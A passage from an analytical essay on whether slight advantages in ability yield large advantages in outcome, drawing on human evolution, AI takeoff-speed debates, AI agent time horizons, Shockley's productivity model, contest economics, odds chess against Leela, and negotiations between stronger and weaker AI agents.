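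This is good evidence that thinking benefited our ancestors, but it doesn't show why. A larger brain is more useful to an animal whose neighbours have more to teach it, so cumulative culture could itself have driven the growth in brain size. The benefit is also measured in surviving offspring, which can be a poor guide to achievement. Yudkowsky himself notes that the mathematician John von Neumann had only one child.

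The change in the brain was also large by some measures. A human brain weighs about three and a half times as much as a chimpanzee's and has more than twice as many neurons in the cortex. Humans also acquired language and a habit of teaching over about six million years of separate evolution. Because culture depended on these changes, they count against explaining the gap by culture alone. They also make the human case a poor example of a slight advantage.

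Yudkowsky thinks most of the difference lies in how the brain works rather than in its size. Organs can change size quickly when selection is strong, so if enlarging the brain of *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had been enough to make a human, evolution would probably have done it much sooner. The argument is plausible, but it doesn't show that the improvements in the brain's design were few or small, because nobody has a way to count them.

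The AI researcher Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, explains the jump differently. Chimpanzees were not selected mainly for skill at technology, science or passing on knowledge, so there could have been "simple changes to chimps" that would have made them much better at these things (quoted in Ngo 2020, *Continuing the takeoffs debate*). There was little selection for such changes until conditions favoured them. Progress was then fast because so many easy improvements were still available.

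AI companies, by contrast, want useful systems from the start. They would make the easy improvements as soon as they found them, so ability should rise more steadily. A system at the chimpanzee's stage of development would already be worth money, because its makers would have trained it for useful work.

Christiano's explanation assumes that evolution did not select for cumulative culture even where it would have been useful. In *Continuing the takeoffs debate*, Ngo asks whether other species lack even a primitive cumulative culture for that reason, or because a little culture is of little use to an animal that is not already close to human. If it is of little use, selecting for culture from the beginning would have brought small gains for a long time and then a jump. Henrich's formula suggests steadier progress, since a species that copied slightly better could retain slightly harder techniques.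 But if those techniques supported a larger population, growth could still speed up abruptly.

One reader replied to Ngo that simple changes must have existed, since humans evolved somehow. For AI, the important question is whether developers would overlook changes that are just as simple. Human evolution doesn't show whether they would, because it involved no deliberate search for such changes.

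In a 2021 exchange with Christiano, Yudkowsky argued that chimpanzees are useless for advanced technology because their abilities are not general. Evolution never selected humans for building nuclear power plants either, but brains it had shaped for chipping hand axes and outwitting other people turned out to be general enough to build them. This is a strong reply to the view that humans can do science because evolution selected for it. It is weaker against Christiano's forecast, because developers who reward usefulness across many tasks also reward generality, and could reach it in smaller steps.

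Quintin Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, attributes the human jump to culture. Before culture, animals passed on their genes but almost nothing they had learned. Once people could pass on what they learned, knowledge built up across generations. AI developers can already carry what one system learns into the next, so they can't make the same gain by acquiring that ability.

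### Whether there is another threshold above humans

People still lose a great deal of what they learn. A surgeon can write a textbook, but a trainee needs years of practice to acquire the surgeon's skill. A computer program can pass on a skill exactly. In Henrich's model, perfect copying means that a and b are both zero, so average skill neither fades nor improves by accident. Any improvement has to come from deliberate work, but useful improvements then last, even in a group of one.

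That could be the kind of step from zero to one that Vinding thinks is behind us. But a program of average human ability could copy its skills just as exactly, so the step does not depend on being slightly more intelligent than the most capable human.

Vinding's case against another threshold is mainly about understanding. He quotes the economist Robin Hanson, who argues that goldfish can't understand people because they seem to have no abstract understanding of anything. Humans do have it, so a more intelligent mind need not baffle them as people baffle goldfish. The writer Ramez Naam takes the extreme case of a computer built around a star. People can already calculate limits on how much it could compute, and the speed of light limits how quickly several such machines could exchange messages.

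These examples make it unlikely that a machine's actions would be as far beyond human understanding as science is beyond a chimpanzee's. But understanding something in general terms is little help in competing with it. A chess player who knows every rule and has a fair idea of how Stockfish works will still lose to it.

Yudkowsky proposes a threshold in the ability to redesign one's own mind. A mind too weak to find important improvements would stall without outside help, while a stronger one would use each improvement to find the next and improve faster and faster. He expects few minds to fall in between, so a small difference near the threshold could determine whether a mind stalls or speeds up, much as a small difference does for Henrich's net makers.

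Yudkowsky argues that there is room above human intelligence by pointing out that most people can't multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He also knows of no reason why intelligence should become much harder to improve just beyond the human level. Both points support further progress, but they fit steady progress as well as a sudden jump. He calls the minimum conditions for such a jump a "great open uncertainty". Human evolution is little help in finding them, because only one species made a comparable leap, and it did so without redesigning its own brain.

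## Small differences that compound over many steps

A small difference in ability can lead to a large difference in results without any threshold, if a task has many steps and a single mistake ruins it. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability p, whatever happened on earlier steps. It gets two steps right with probability p × p, and n steps right with probability p^n. Setting p^n equal to 0.5 and taking logarithms gives the length of task that the agent completes half the time:

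n = ln(0.5)/ln(p).

The table compares three agents that differ very little on any one step.

| Success per step | Steps completed half the time | Chance of completing 10 steps | Chance of completing 100 steps | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | about 69 | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.5% | about 138 | 95% | 61% | 0.7% |
| 99.9% | about 693 | 99% | 90% | 37% |

The best of these agents is less than 1 per cent better than the worst at each step, but it completes tasks ten times as long. On a 10-step task, their success rates are still fairly close. On a 1,000-step task, the best agent succeeds more than a third of the time, while the worst succeeds about once in 23,000 attempts. The agents aren't competing, so prizes that depend on rank don't explain this gap.

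Whether the difference between the agents is small depends on the unit. The best agent gets only 0.9 per cent more steps right than the worst, but it makes a tenth as many mistakes. When mistakes are rare, the task length n is about 0.69 divided by the error rate, so halving the error rate doubles n. If we measure ability by the average number of steps per mistake, n rises in proportion to ability. This is the reparametrization argument again, but here there is a practical reason to prefer steps per mistake as the unit, because a 10-step test on which every agent scores at least 90 per cent can easily hide a tenfold difference in the length of task they can complete.

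The formula no longer applies if the agent can repair its mistakes. Suppose an agent gets 99 per cent of steps right, and notices and fixes nine out of ten of its errors. Then only one step in 1,000 stays wrong, so it can complete 693 steps half the time. That is five times as many steps as an agent can complete if it gets 99.5 per cent right and never checks its work.

The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. If an agent instead understood half of its tasks perfectly and the other half not at all, it would succeed 50 per cent of the time however long the tasks were. Slightly better accuracy on each step would then make no difference.

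### Adding up numbers

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, used the same formula to argue that AI can keep improving on long tasks while its gains on short ones shrink. To complete a one-step task half the time, an agent needs an accuracy of 50 per cent per step. It needs 71 per cent for two steps, 84 per cent for four, 92 per cent for eight and 96 per cent for sixteen, so each doubling in length requires a smaller gain in accuracy than the last.

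They then tested language models on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model had a dictionary that assigned a number between −99 and 99 to each of many five-letter words. On every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its attempts. A model with a constant accuracy of 99 per cent would take about 69 turns to reach a 50 per cent chance of a mistake. The formula fits badly here because accuracy fell during the task. First-turn accuracy may also overstate the models' skill, since the total starts at zero and the first addition is trivial.

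To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns to vary the share of wrong answers. Models made more mistakes on turn 100 when the record contained more wrong answers. Larger models stayed more accurate when the record was long and had no errors, but errors in the record still made them less accurate. Errors in the record did not reduce the accuracy of Qwen3 models that reason before answering, even when every earlier answer was wrong.

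One mistake makes a model more likely to make another. This effect matters in tasks where the model could still recover from the first mistake. If a single mistake ruins a task, the effect can't reduce the length of task a model can complete, because the task has already failed when the effect begins.

Reasoning also let models do much more in a single turn. Given a whole list of words at once, GPT-5 found the right total at least 80 per cent of the time for lists of up to 2,176 words. Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 words and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. If the formula held, GPT-5 got about 99.99 per cent of steps right and Claude 4 Sonnet about 99.95 per cent, so a difference of 0.04 percentage points in per-step accuracy made a fivefold difference in list length. These estimates are rough, because a model can add parts of the list separately and combine the results, so the steps may not form a single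 chain.

### Half-lives and time horizons

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures their time horizons on more realistic tasks, mostly in software, by how long the tasks take skilled people. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and had reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

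The philosopher Toby Ord (2025) suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that such results follow the per-step formula, with each minute of human working time as a step. He proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute. It would then have a half-life, like a radioactive atom, and doubling the length of a task would square its chance of success. On this account, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with its 59-minute horizon, got through 98.8 per cent of minutes without failing. A horizon of 27 hours corresponds to 99.96 per cent, so a gain of about one percentage point would make the horizon about 27 times as long.

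The assumption of a constant failure rate can be tested by comparing success at different task lengths. If it holds, an agent should succeed 80 per cent of the time on tasks about a third as long as its 50 per cent horizon, since ln(0.8)/ln(0.5) is 0.32. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this predicts an 80 per cent horizon of 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15, which Ord considered close enough given the noise in the data. The fit was much worse for Claude Opus 4.5. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives its horizon as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50 per cent success but only 27 minutes at 80 per cent, compared with the 93 minutes a constant rate predicts.

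Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, after a new analysis of METR's data. It used the Weibull curve, in which the chance of completing a task of length t is

exp(−(t/s)^k),

where s sets the time scale and k sets how the failure rate changes. A k of 1 means a constant rate, and a lower k means a rate that falls as the task goes on. The estimates in Ord's *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* are about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. If an agent completes half of its tasks at one length, a constant rate predicts that it will complete 25 per cent of tasks twice as long. With a k of 0.6 the figure is 35 per cent, and with 0.37 it is 41 per cent, so success falls more slowly than the simple formula predicts.

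However, a lower k makes very high reliability harder to reach. An agent with a five-hour horizon would succeed 99 per cent of the time on tasks of about four minutes if its failure rate were constant, but only on tasks of about 16 seconds if k were 0.6. METR's own curve fits the data about as well as the Weibull but gives a 99 per cent horizon about 20 times longer, so Ord considers horizons at this level of reliability deeply uncertain.

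Even the horizons at 50 per cent can be very uncertain. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives a 50 per cent horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a range from 5 to 66 hours. One reason is that the older set of tasks had become too easy. METR (2026) acknowledged in January that the set contained relatively few tasks the newest models could not do.

The failure rate may also only appear to fall, as Zhao (2026) explains in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Suppose an agent's failure rate never changes during a task, but half of the tasks at every length are hard, with a half-life of one hour, and half are easy, with a half-life of 16 hours. The agent completes 45 per cent of four-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would then complete 4 per cent of 16-hour tasks, but it completes 25 per cent, nearly all of them easy ones.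 A curve fitted to these results would make the agent appear to become more reliable as it works.

Zhao used repeated attempts at the same tasks to test whether an agent's failure rate changes within a task. If the rate is constant, and long tasks are as hard per minute as short ones, an agent should complete a one-hour task twice in a row as often as it completes a two-hour task once. Zhao found no evidence in METR's data that the rate falls within tasks. For five leading models in the first release of the data, including GPT-5, two short successes were more likely than one long one, which suggests that the rate rises.

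That result depends on assumptions that the data can't confirm. When Zhao kept only the tasks in the second release that people had actually been timed on, the result was no longer clear for any leading model. Long tasks may also be harder per minute than short ones. Separating the two explanations would require testing the same task at several lengths, which METR never does. Until someone runs that test, it remains possible that mistakes compound within a task at least as strongly as Ord first thought, even though the overall success curve falls more slowly.

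### Long tasks in real research

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed 46 per cent of internal research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 per cent of those that would take four to eight. With a constant failure rate, doubling the length of a task would square the success rate, giving about 21 per cent for the longer tasks, so that assumption is again too pessimistic. Variation in difficulty could explain this too, because the agents succeeded at 79 per cent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25 per cent of those that involved writing code to run finished models.

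These results put the 50 per cent horizon at four hours or less, far below 27. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such figures to argue that forecasts based on METR's trend badly overestimate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is growing. The two sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, but the difference is too large to ignore. One likely reason for it is that a computer can check the answers to METR's headline tasks. When an agent can run such checks as it works, it can find and fix its mistakes.

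METR also tried tasks that depend on judgement. Models designed new tests for AI, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Greater accuracy on the other steps won't complete a project if one step requires a good choice of research question and the agent can't make one.

### Shockley's eight factors

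The physicist William Shockley (1957), in *On the Statistics of Individual Variations of Productivity in Research Laboratories*, found that some researchers published at least fifty times as fast as others. People differ far less in how fast they run a mile or speak. Shockley explained the larger gap in publication rates by treating output as the product of many factors. If it is, the logarithm of the publication rate should follow a bell curve, as it roughly did.

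He listed eight things a scientist needs in order to publish a paper:

- finding a good problem
- working on it
- recognising a worthwhile result
- knowing when to stop and write it up
- writing well enough
- learning from criticism
- submitting the paper to a journal
- persisting with any changes the journal wants

If output is proportional to each of eight abilities, someone who is 50 per cent better in all eight publishes about 26 times as much (1.5^8).

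A 50 per cent advantage in every factor is large. When eight factors are multiplied together, a 10 per cent advantage in each multiplies output by 2.1, and a 1 per cent advantage in each raises it by only 8 per cent. Eight factors are too few to turn a very small advantage into a very large one, unlike the hundreds of steps in a long AI task.

The result also depends on whether the same people are good at all eight factors. Suppose that being one standard deviation above average in a factor makes a person 1.5 times as good at it. If a single ability determined all eight, about one scientist in six would publish at least 26 times as much as the typical scientist. If the factors varied independently, only about one in 430 would. General intelligence probably helps with several of the factors, but submitting a paper and persisting in making changes to it depend at least as much on temperament.

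Some of the factors have a ceiling. If each of the eight were a hurdle, a scientist who cleared each one 60 per cent of the time would complete 1.7 per cent of projects, and one who cleared each 90 per cent of the time would complete 43 per cent, again a ratio of about 26. But improving from 90 to 100 per cent would multiply the second scientist's output by only 2.3. When the number of steps is fixed, improvements near the top multiply output by less and less. They continue to produce large gains only if the scientist can take on projects with more steps.

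Shockley's evidence fits multiplication but doesn't establish it. A scientist whose first papers succeed may get more money and assistants, and so publish faster without any greater ability. The number of papers is also a poor measure of how much someone has discovered. *William Shockley on what makes a person who publishes a lot*, a post on the blog Dynamic Ecology, traces the roots of Shockley's later support for eugenics to this paper, another reason not to treat the spread in publications as a measure of inborn talent.

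### Cooperation in repeated games

Mistakes can also compound between people. In *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) gave participants a reasoning test and sorted them into higher- and lower-scoring groups. Within each group, pairs played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which both players do well if they cooperate but each can gain a little by betraying the other. After each round, the pair had a three-in-four chance of playing another.

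Higher- and lower-scoring groups cooperated at similar rates at first. Cooperation then rose to a large majority of choices in the higher-scoring groups but stayed much lower in the others. The researchers attributed much of the gap to strategic errors, in which a player betrayed a cooperative partner for a small immediate gain and lost more in later rounds. When future rounds were less likely, and cooperation was therefore less beneficial, the groups differed little.

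Such an error can lose a player far more points than it gains. Suppose each player gets 48 points a round when both cooperate and 25 when both betray, while a player who betrays a cooperator gets 50. Betraying a cooperator then gains the player 2 points at once. If the partner stops cooperating in response, the player loses 23 points in each later round. There are three later rounds on average, so the average loss is 69 points.

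A mistake by either player can end the cooperation. In a game of four rounds, the pair makes eight choices. If each choice has a 1 per cent chance of being a mistaken betrayal, the pair finishes the game without one 92 per cent of the time. If the chance is 5 per cent, they do so 66 per cent of the time. People who have just been betrayed may also distrust their next partner, so one mistake could reduce cooperation across the group.

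The experiment is good evidence that differences in reasoning ability can lead to large differences in how well groups cooperate. It is weaker evidence about slight differences, because the researchers compared the upper and lower parts of the score range. Sorting also gave the high scorers high-scoring partners. One high scorer in a low-scoring group could not have produced the same result, since cooperation needs both partners.

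## Contests in which a slight edge takes the prize

Repetition also magnifies the effect of small differences in skill between rivals, because luck tends to even out over a series of games. Under the Elo formula, a chess player rated 100 points above an opponent has an expected score of 64 per cent in a single game. If we ignore draws and treat that as the chance of winning each game, the stronger player wins a five-game match 75 per cent of the time and a 25-game match 93 per cent of the time.

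A player who is only 10 points stronger wins a single game 51.4 per cent of the time and a 25-game match 56 per cent of the time, and would need a match of about 2,600 games to have a 93 per cent chance of winning. The stronger player's expected lead grows in proportion to the number of games, but the random variation grows only with its square root. A player with a tenth of the edge therefore needs about a hundred times as many games to have the same chance of winning the match.

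Real matches are far shorter than that. In November 2026 Javokhir Sindarov challenged the world chess champion, Gukesh Dommaraju, to a match of 14 games in Geneva. Kommersant's *Без сомнений в узбеке* gives Sindarov's rating as 2782 and Gukesh's as 2710, and calls the gap huge for a title match. A lead of 72 points means an expected score of 60 per cent per game. If draws are ignored, Sindarov had about a 70 per cent chance of winning the match and a 15 per cent chance of losing it, and the remaining possibility was a tie.

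Draws help the stronger player if the expected score stays the same. If 60 per cent of games are drawn, Sindarov must win about 30 per cent and lose only 10 per cent to score 60 per cent overall. His chance of winning the match outright then rises to about 86 per cent, because the weaker player gets fewer lucky wins. At the halfway mark Sindarov led by two wins to none, with five draws, according to Defector's *Javokhir Sindarov Is Putting The Pressure On Gukesh Dommaraju* (2026).

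### How decisive a contest is

Economists often describe contests with a simple formula. If two rivals have abilities a and b, the first wins with probability

a^r/(a^r + b^r),

where r measures how decisive the contest is. In a raffle, where a and b are the numbers of tickets each person has bought, r is 1. Someone with 10 per cent more tickets wins 1.1/2.1 of the time, or 52 per cent. If r were 20, a 10 per cent edge would win 87 per cent of the time, since 1.1^20 is about 6.7 and 6.7/7.7 is 0.87.

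| Edge in ability | r = 1 | r = 5 | r = 20 | r = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.2% | 51% | 55% | 73% |
| 10% | 52% | 62% | 87% | over 99.9% |

A large field reduces the favourite's chances. If one contestant has a 10 per cent edge over each of 99 equal rivals and r is 20, the favourite's chance of winning is 6.7/(6.7 + 99), or about 6 per cent. This is still nearly seven times the chance of any one rival.

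The reparametrization argument also applies to r. If we measured ability by a^20 instead of a, the 10 per cent edge would become about 570 per cent, and r would fall from 20 to 1. The table is therefore informative only where ability has a fixed unit, as a count of tickets does.

### Superstars and chief executives

In some markets, a slightly better performer can win a large prize without a formal contest. The economist Sherwin Rosen analysed such markets in *The Economics of Superstars* (1981). They arise when buyers prefer one excellent performance to several mediocre ones, and when a performer can reach more people at little extra cost, as a singer can with a recording.

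Suppose every listener values one singer's recording at $10.10 and a rival's at $10.00, and copies cost nothing to make. Even if the rival gives the recording away, the better singer can charge just under 10 cents and keep every listener. That brings in about $100,000 from a million listeners, or $10 million from a hundred million, while the rival earns nothing. If two singing teachers differed in quality by the same amount and had ten pupils each, their incomes would differ by about a dollar.

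*Stardom and Talent* (Adler, 2005) reports that economists disagree about how talent relates to success in the arts. Rosen thought stars are more talented than other artists, but by much less than their success suggests. Adler's own theory doesn't require any difference in talent. People enjoy an artist more when they can talk about the work with others who know it, so an artist who gets an early lead by luck can keep it.

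The economists Gabaix and Landier applied Rosen's idea to the heads of large American companies in *Why Has CEO Pay Increased So Much?* (2008). In their model, a talented manager raises the value of any company by the same percentage, so the same talent is worth more money to a larger company. Suppose one manager would add 0.01 per cent more than another to a company's value. That difference is worth $10 million to a company valued at $100 billion, but only $1 million to one valued at $10 billion. The larger company can therefore outbid the smaller one for the better manager, who earns between $1 million and $10 million more than the other.

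When Gabaix and Landier fitted the model to data on pay and company size, they found extremely small differences in talent. Replacing the 250th most talented chief executive with the most talented would raise the company's value by only 0.016 per cent. Yet the top executive earns over 500 per cent more than the 250th, mainly because the top executive runs a far larger company. Company size is roughly inversely proportional to rank, so the largest company is about 250 times the size of the 250th.

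The pay gap can also grow while talent stays the same. American chief executives' pay rose sixfold between 1980 and 2003, as did the market value of large companies. In the model, the rise in company value fully explains the rise in pay. Gabaix, Landier and Sauvagnat report in *CEO Pay and Firm Size* that pay continued to follow company value in later years. Company value fell by 17 per cent and pay by 28 per cent in 2007–2009, then company value rose by 19 per cent and pay by 22 per cent in 2009–2011.

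Gabaix and Landier inferred talent from pay instead of measuring it, and their inference depends on companies competing freely for managers. On the rival "skimming" view, chief executives earn so much partly because they have too much influence over the boards that set their pay. Gabaix and Landier reply that, if skimming explained the whole rise since the early 1980s, the average chief executive would be stealing about 80 per cent of their pay, which they find implausible. That is a reasonable objection to skimming as the only explanation, but larger companies also have more money to skim, so we can't tell from the link between pay and company size how much of the pay reflects talent.

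The economist David Autor (2026) notes in his lecture slides *Superstars and Mediocrities* that talent in such models is also "essentially ordinal". The 0.016 per cent is therefore a difference in company value, and the difference in the two managers' ability remains unknown.

Pay is also a poor measure of a winner's effect on the world. In the model, the top manager's extra pay equals what all the companies together would lose if that manager became the least able and everyone else moved up a place. This is a lot of money for one person but a tiny part of what the companies are worth. Likewise, if the star singer retired, listeners would lose only 1 per cent of the value of their music, although the star had all the income and the other singer had none.

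### Chess without a queen

When one chess player is much stronger than the other, they sometimes play at odds, with the stronger player starting without one or more pieces. These games show how large a disadvantage in resources a difference in skill can overcome. By the usual count, a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, so a full set without the king is worth 39 points.

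In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal describes playing against the engine Stockfish 14 with some of its pieces removed. titotal estimated their own rating at about 1100 and gave Stockfish's as 3549, which would give titotal about a one-in-a-million chance of winning an ordinary game. When Stockfish started without its queen, titotal lost only one game out of ten. Without its two bishops, Stockfish won two games out of four. Without a rook, it won about 20 games in a row before titotal drew one, and titotal took about 30 more games to get a win.

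titotal's method was to avoid bad mistakes and exchange pieces at every opportunity. A player with a full set has 30 per cent more material than an opponent without a queen (39 points against 30). Once the players have exchanged all their bishops and knights, the advantage grows to 50 per cent (27 against 18), and the engine has fewer pieces left to set traps with. An extra rook was less useful because it starts in a corner and usually matters late in the game. By then Stockfish had often won back most of the material.

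titotal was answering a comparison by Robert Miles, who likened humanity fighting a superior AI to an amateur playing a grandmaster and thought it pointless to plan the details of such a fight. titotal replied that an amateur can beat even Stockfish, given an extra queen.

Readers of the LessWrong version, *When do brains beat brawn in chess?*, objected that Stockfish was the wrong engine for this test. It looks for the best move against perfect replies, so it passes up traps that a perfect opponent would avoid, even when the actual opponent would probably fall into them. One reader had seen it move its king to the edge of the action in lost positions, which delayed checkmate but made the opponent's win easier. Strong human players do set such traps. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura gave away his queen in every game of an online series and still reached a rating of 2500 on the site. Those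 games were fast, and the sacrifice was a somewhat smaller handicap than starting without a queen.

Developers then built an engine for handicap games, starting from Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine about as strong as Stockfish that learned by playing against itself. At first they only changed a setting called contempt, so that Leela's calculations assumed weaker play from its opponent. Later they trained separate neural networks for particular handicaps, which were much stronger, according to a team member's account in *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*. They trained the queen-odds network against a model of strong human players, including their mistakes.

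A developer of the Go engine KataGo described a related method in the LessWrong discussion. In some training games, one side can examine up to eight times as many lines of play as the other, and both sides have this information as input. The side with more computing power learns to choose positions where its opponent is likely to make a mistake, and the other side learns to keep the game simple, much as titotal did.

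Leela's results at knight odds changed soon after the specialised training. In March 2024 the ordinary version lost to the grandmaster David Navara by 7 points to 3 in fast games, according to VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*. A version trained for odds later beat another grandmaster, Awonder Liang, by 9.5 to 4.5, also in fast games. But in January 2025 Joel Benjamin, a 60-year-old grandmaster, beat Leela by 4.5 to 3.5 with an hour for each game and 30 extra seconds a move. He won the first two games by keeping the pawns locked together, which creates the closed positions that engines have long handled badly.

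### Ratings, clocks and prizes

Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who works on the Leela project, estimated in March 2025 the rating a human needs to break even in games with five minutes a side and three extra seconds a move. His figures, quoted in the LessWrong comments, use ratings from the website Lichess. A similar estimate from December 2025 for classical (slow) games uses the ratings of FIDE, the international chess federation.

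| Leela starts without | Rating needed in five-minute games (Lichess) | Rating needed in classical games (FIDE) |
|---|---|---|
| A queen | 2550 | no estimate |
| A rook | 3050 | about 2400 |
| A knight | 3200 | about 2600 |

Given Magnus Carlsen's Lichess rating of 3131, Kaufman expected even him to lose a fast match at knight odds. titotal, with a Lichess blitz rating of 1200, easily beat Stockfish when it played without its queen, but a player would need a rating 1,350 points higher to break even with Leela under the same handicap. The time limit may explain part of this difference, since five minutes leaves little time to spot traps. A LessWrong reviewer nevertheless judged that the queen-odds engine had "severely undermined" titotal's main result.

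The LessWrong post *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds* sorts online games against Leela by handicap, time limit and the human's rating. The handicaps go up to a missing queen and both rooks. Leela always moves quickly, so a longer time limit helps only the human. According to the post, the results probably overstate Leela's strength. People who start winning tend to stop or choose a harder handicap, while people who keep losing play on. Many also copy Leela's fast pace and play worse than they do against other people. In one range of ratings, one user with more than a thousand games distorted the results.

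The comments on the post also show that a large enough handicap defeats even a far stronger player. Someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess beat Leela when it started without its bishops and knights. It took nine games and about 40 minutes. Without those pieces, Leela has only its king, queen, rooks and pawns, and after a few exchanges the human could consider each of its possible moves. titotal was right about large handicaps, although titotal's numbers depended on a poorly suited engine.

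Slower games at rook odds had very different results from fast ones. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes an event on 29 November 2025 in which masters and strong juniors had 90 minutes each plus 30 seconds a move. They played for prize money, mostly on physical boards. Leela moved at blitz speed on a home computer, playing up to 12 games at once.

| Rook odds | Average human rating | Leela's wins, draws and losses | Leela's performance rating |
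|---|---|---|---|
| Blitz (3 minutes + 2 seconds a move) | 2714 | 39, 11, 9 | 2909 |
| Classical (90 minutes + 30 seconds a move) | 2166 | 18, 8, 5 | 2321 |

Leela scored 75 per cent in blitz against grandmasters from the world's top 50, and 71 per cent in classical games against much weaker players in Jerusalem. Its performance rating, which combines the score with the strength of the opposition, was about 600 points lower in the classical games.

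That difference gives a rough value for thinking time. In a 60-move game, a blitz player has five minutes in all and a classical player has two hours, 24 times as long, or about 4.6 doublings. So each doubling was worth about 130 rating points to the humans. At that rate, a player could make up for a 100-point deficit with about 70 per cent more time. The estimate compares two different groups of people, and many of the players in Jerusalem were young and probably better than their ratings.

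Even with two hours and an extra rook, the human players didn't have an easy game. Nobody in Jerusalem won with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as measured by Stockfish, and some players lost with 90 to 92 per cent. The mistakes that lost them games were rarely obvious. Leela kept the position complicated until its opponent overlooked something, and then usually won as the opponent made more small errors.

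A public challenge in March 2026 tested an even larger handicap. Leela started without its queen and its opponent without one knight, and Kaufman offered $300 to the first titled player to score more than half the points over 30 consecutive games. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) reports that Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, mostly played at three minutes a side with no extra time. Kaufman then allowed one extra second a move.

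The extra second per move lowered Leela's performance rating by more than 100 points. Part of that drop came from practice, since most of the players had already tried the faster games. But beating Leela took more than 70 moves on average, so the extra second added over a minute to the original three. Jeffery Xiong, one of the world's best blitz players, won the prize 20 to 14, after losing more games than he won on his first day. No other grandmaster came close. In the next challenge, Leela starts without both knights. An international master had just beaten it convincingly in test games at those odds with the extra second, so Kaufman planned the challenge at three minutes without it.

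Leela is far stronger than any human in a normal game, so these results show what a very large edge can overcome. A slight edge makes up for much less material, and it makes up for less as players get better. Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master. If the relationship is linear, an edge of 100 points is worth a tenth of a knight, or about a third of a pawn. An extra knight is worth only about 200 points to a player rated 900, who will often lose a piece by accident anyway, so at that level an edge of 100 points can make up for half a knight.

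### Bargaining between unequal AI agents

In bargaining, the better side usually gets a larger share rather than the whole prize. Researchers can now study this easily with AI agents, by having a stronger or a weaker model bargain on behalf of the same person or over the same goods.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a December 2025 experiment in which Claude models traded on behalf of 69 Anthropic employees. Claude interviewed each person about what they wanted to buy and sell, and then an agent with a $100 budget negotiated for them without further help. The real goods on offer included a snowboard and a bag of 19 ping-pong balls. Anthropic ran four copies of the market at once. In two of them, every agent was Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's leading model. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest model, instead of Opus. The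 employees then exchanged the goods traded in one of the all-Opus markets, where the agents had made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

For the same item, an Opus seller received $2.68 more on average than a Haiku seller, and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer. Each difference was about an eighth of the mean price of $20.05. The gap was sometimes much larger. Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38. People with Opus also completed about two more deals than people with Haiku.

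These averages include only completed trades. If Opus was also better at finding promising trades, it may be less skilled at haggling than the price effects suggest. Opus still helped its users more than their instructions did. Telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no clear effect on prices once Anthropic accounted for how much each person had initially asked for.

The people with the weaker agent did not seem to notice. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Haiku's deals at 4.06 and Opus's at 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's results and 11 preferred Haiku's. That split could easily have happened by chance, though a survey this small could also have missed a real preference. People would also find it hard to recognise a difference of a couple of dollars on a second-hand item as unfair without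 knowing what another agent would have got.

An earlier simulation found losses of a similar size for sellers but smaller ones for buyers. In *The Automated but Risky Game*, Zhu, Sun and colleagues (2025) had models negotiate over cars, electronics and houses. Their baseline was deals between two copies of DeepSeek-R1, one of the strongest negotiators they tested. A weaker model paid 1 to 2 per cent more when it replaced the buyer and received 7 to 14 per cent less when it replaced the seller. The weaker models were GPT-3.5 and two small Qwen models, so the gap in ability was very large.

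In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) tested models closer in ability. In their simulated supply chain, a seller and a buyer had up to ten rounds to agree on a quantity of goods and a payment. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high or low. One set of negotiations paired GPT-5.2, OpenAI's top model in the study, with the smaller GPT-5-mini.

As the seller, GPT-5.2 made an average profit of $931 from GPT-5-mini, which made only $680 when the roles were reversed. GPT-5.2 held out for almost half a round longer. Upgrading the buyer from GPT-5-mini to GPT-5.2 raised the buyer's share of the joint profit from 41.9 to 52.3 per cent against a GPT-5-mini seller, but only from 35.2 to 37.9 per cent against a GPT-5.2 seller.

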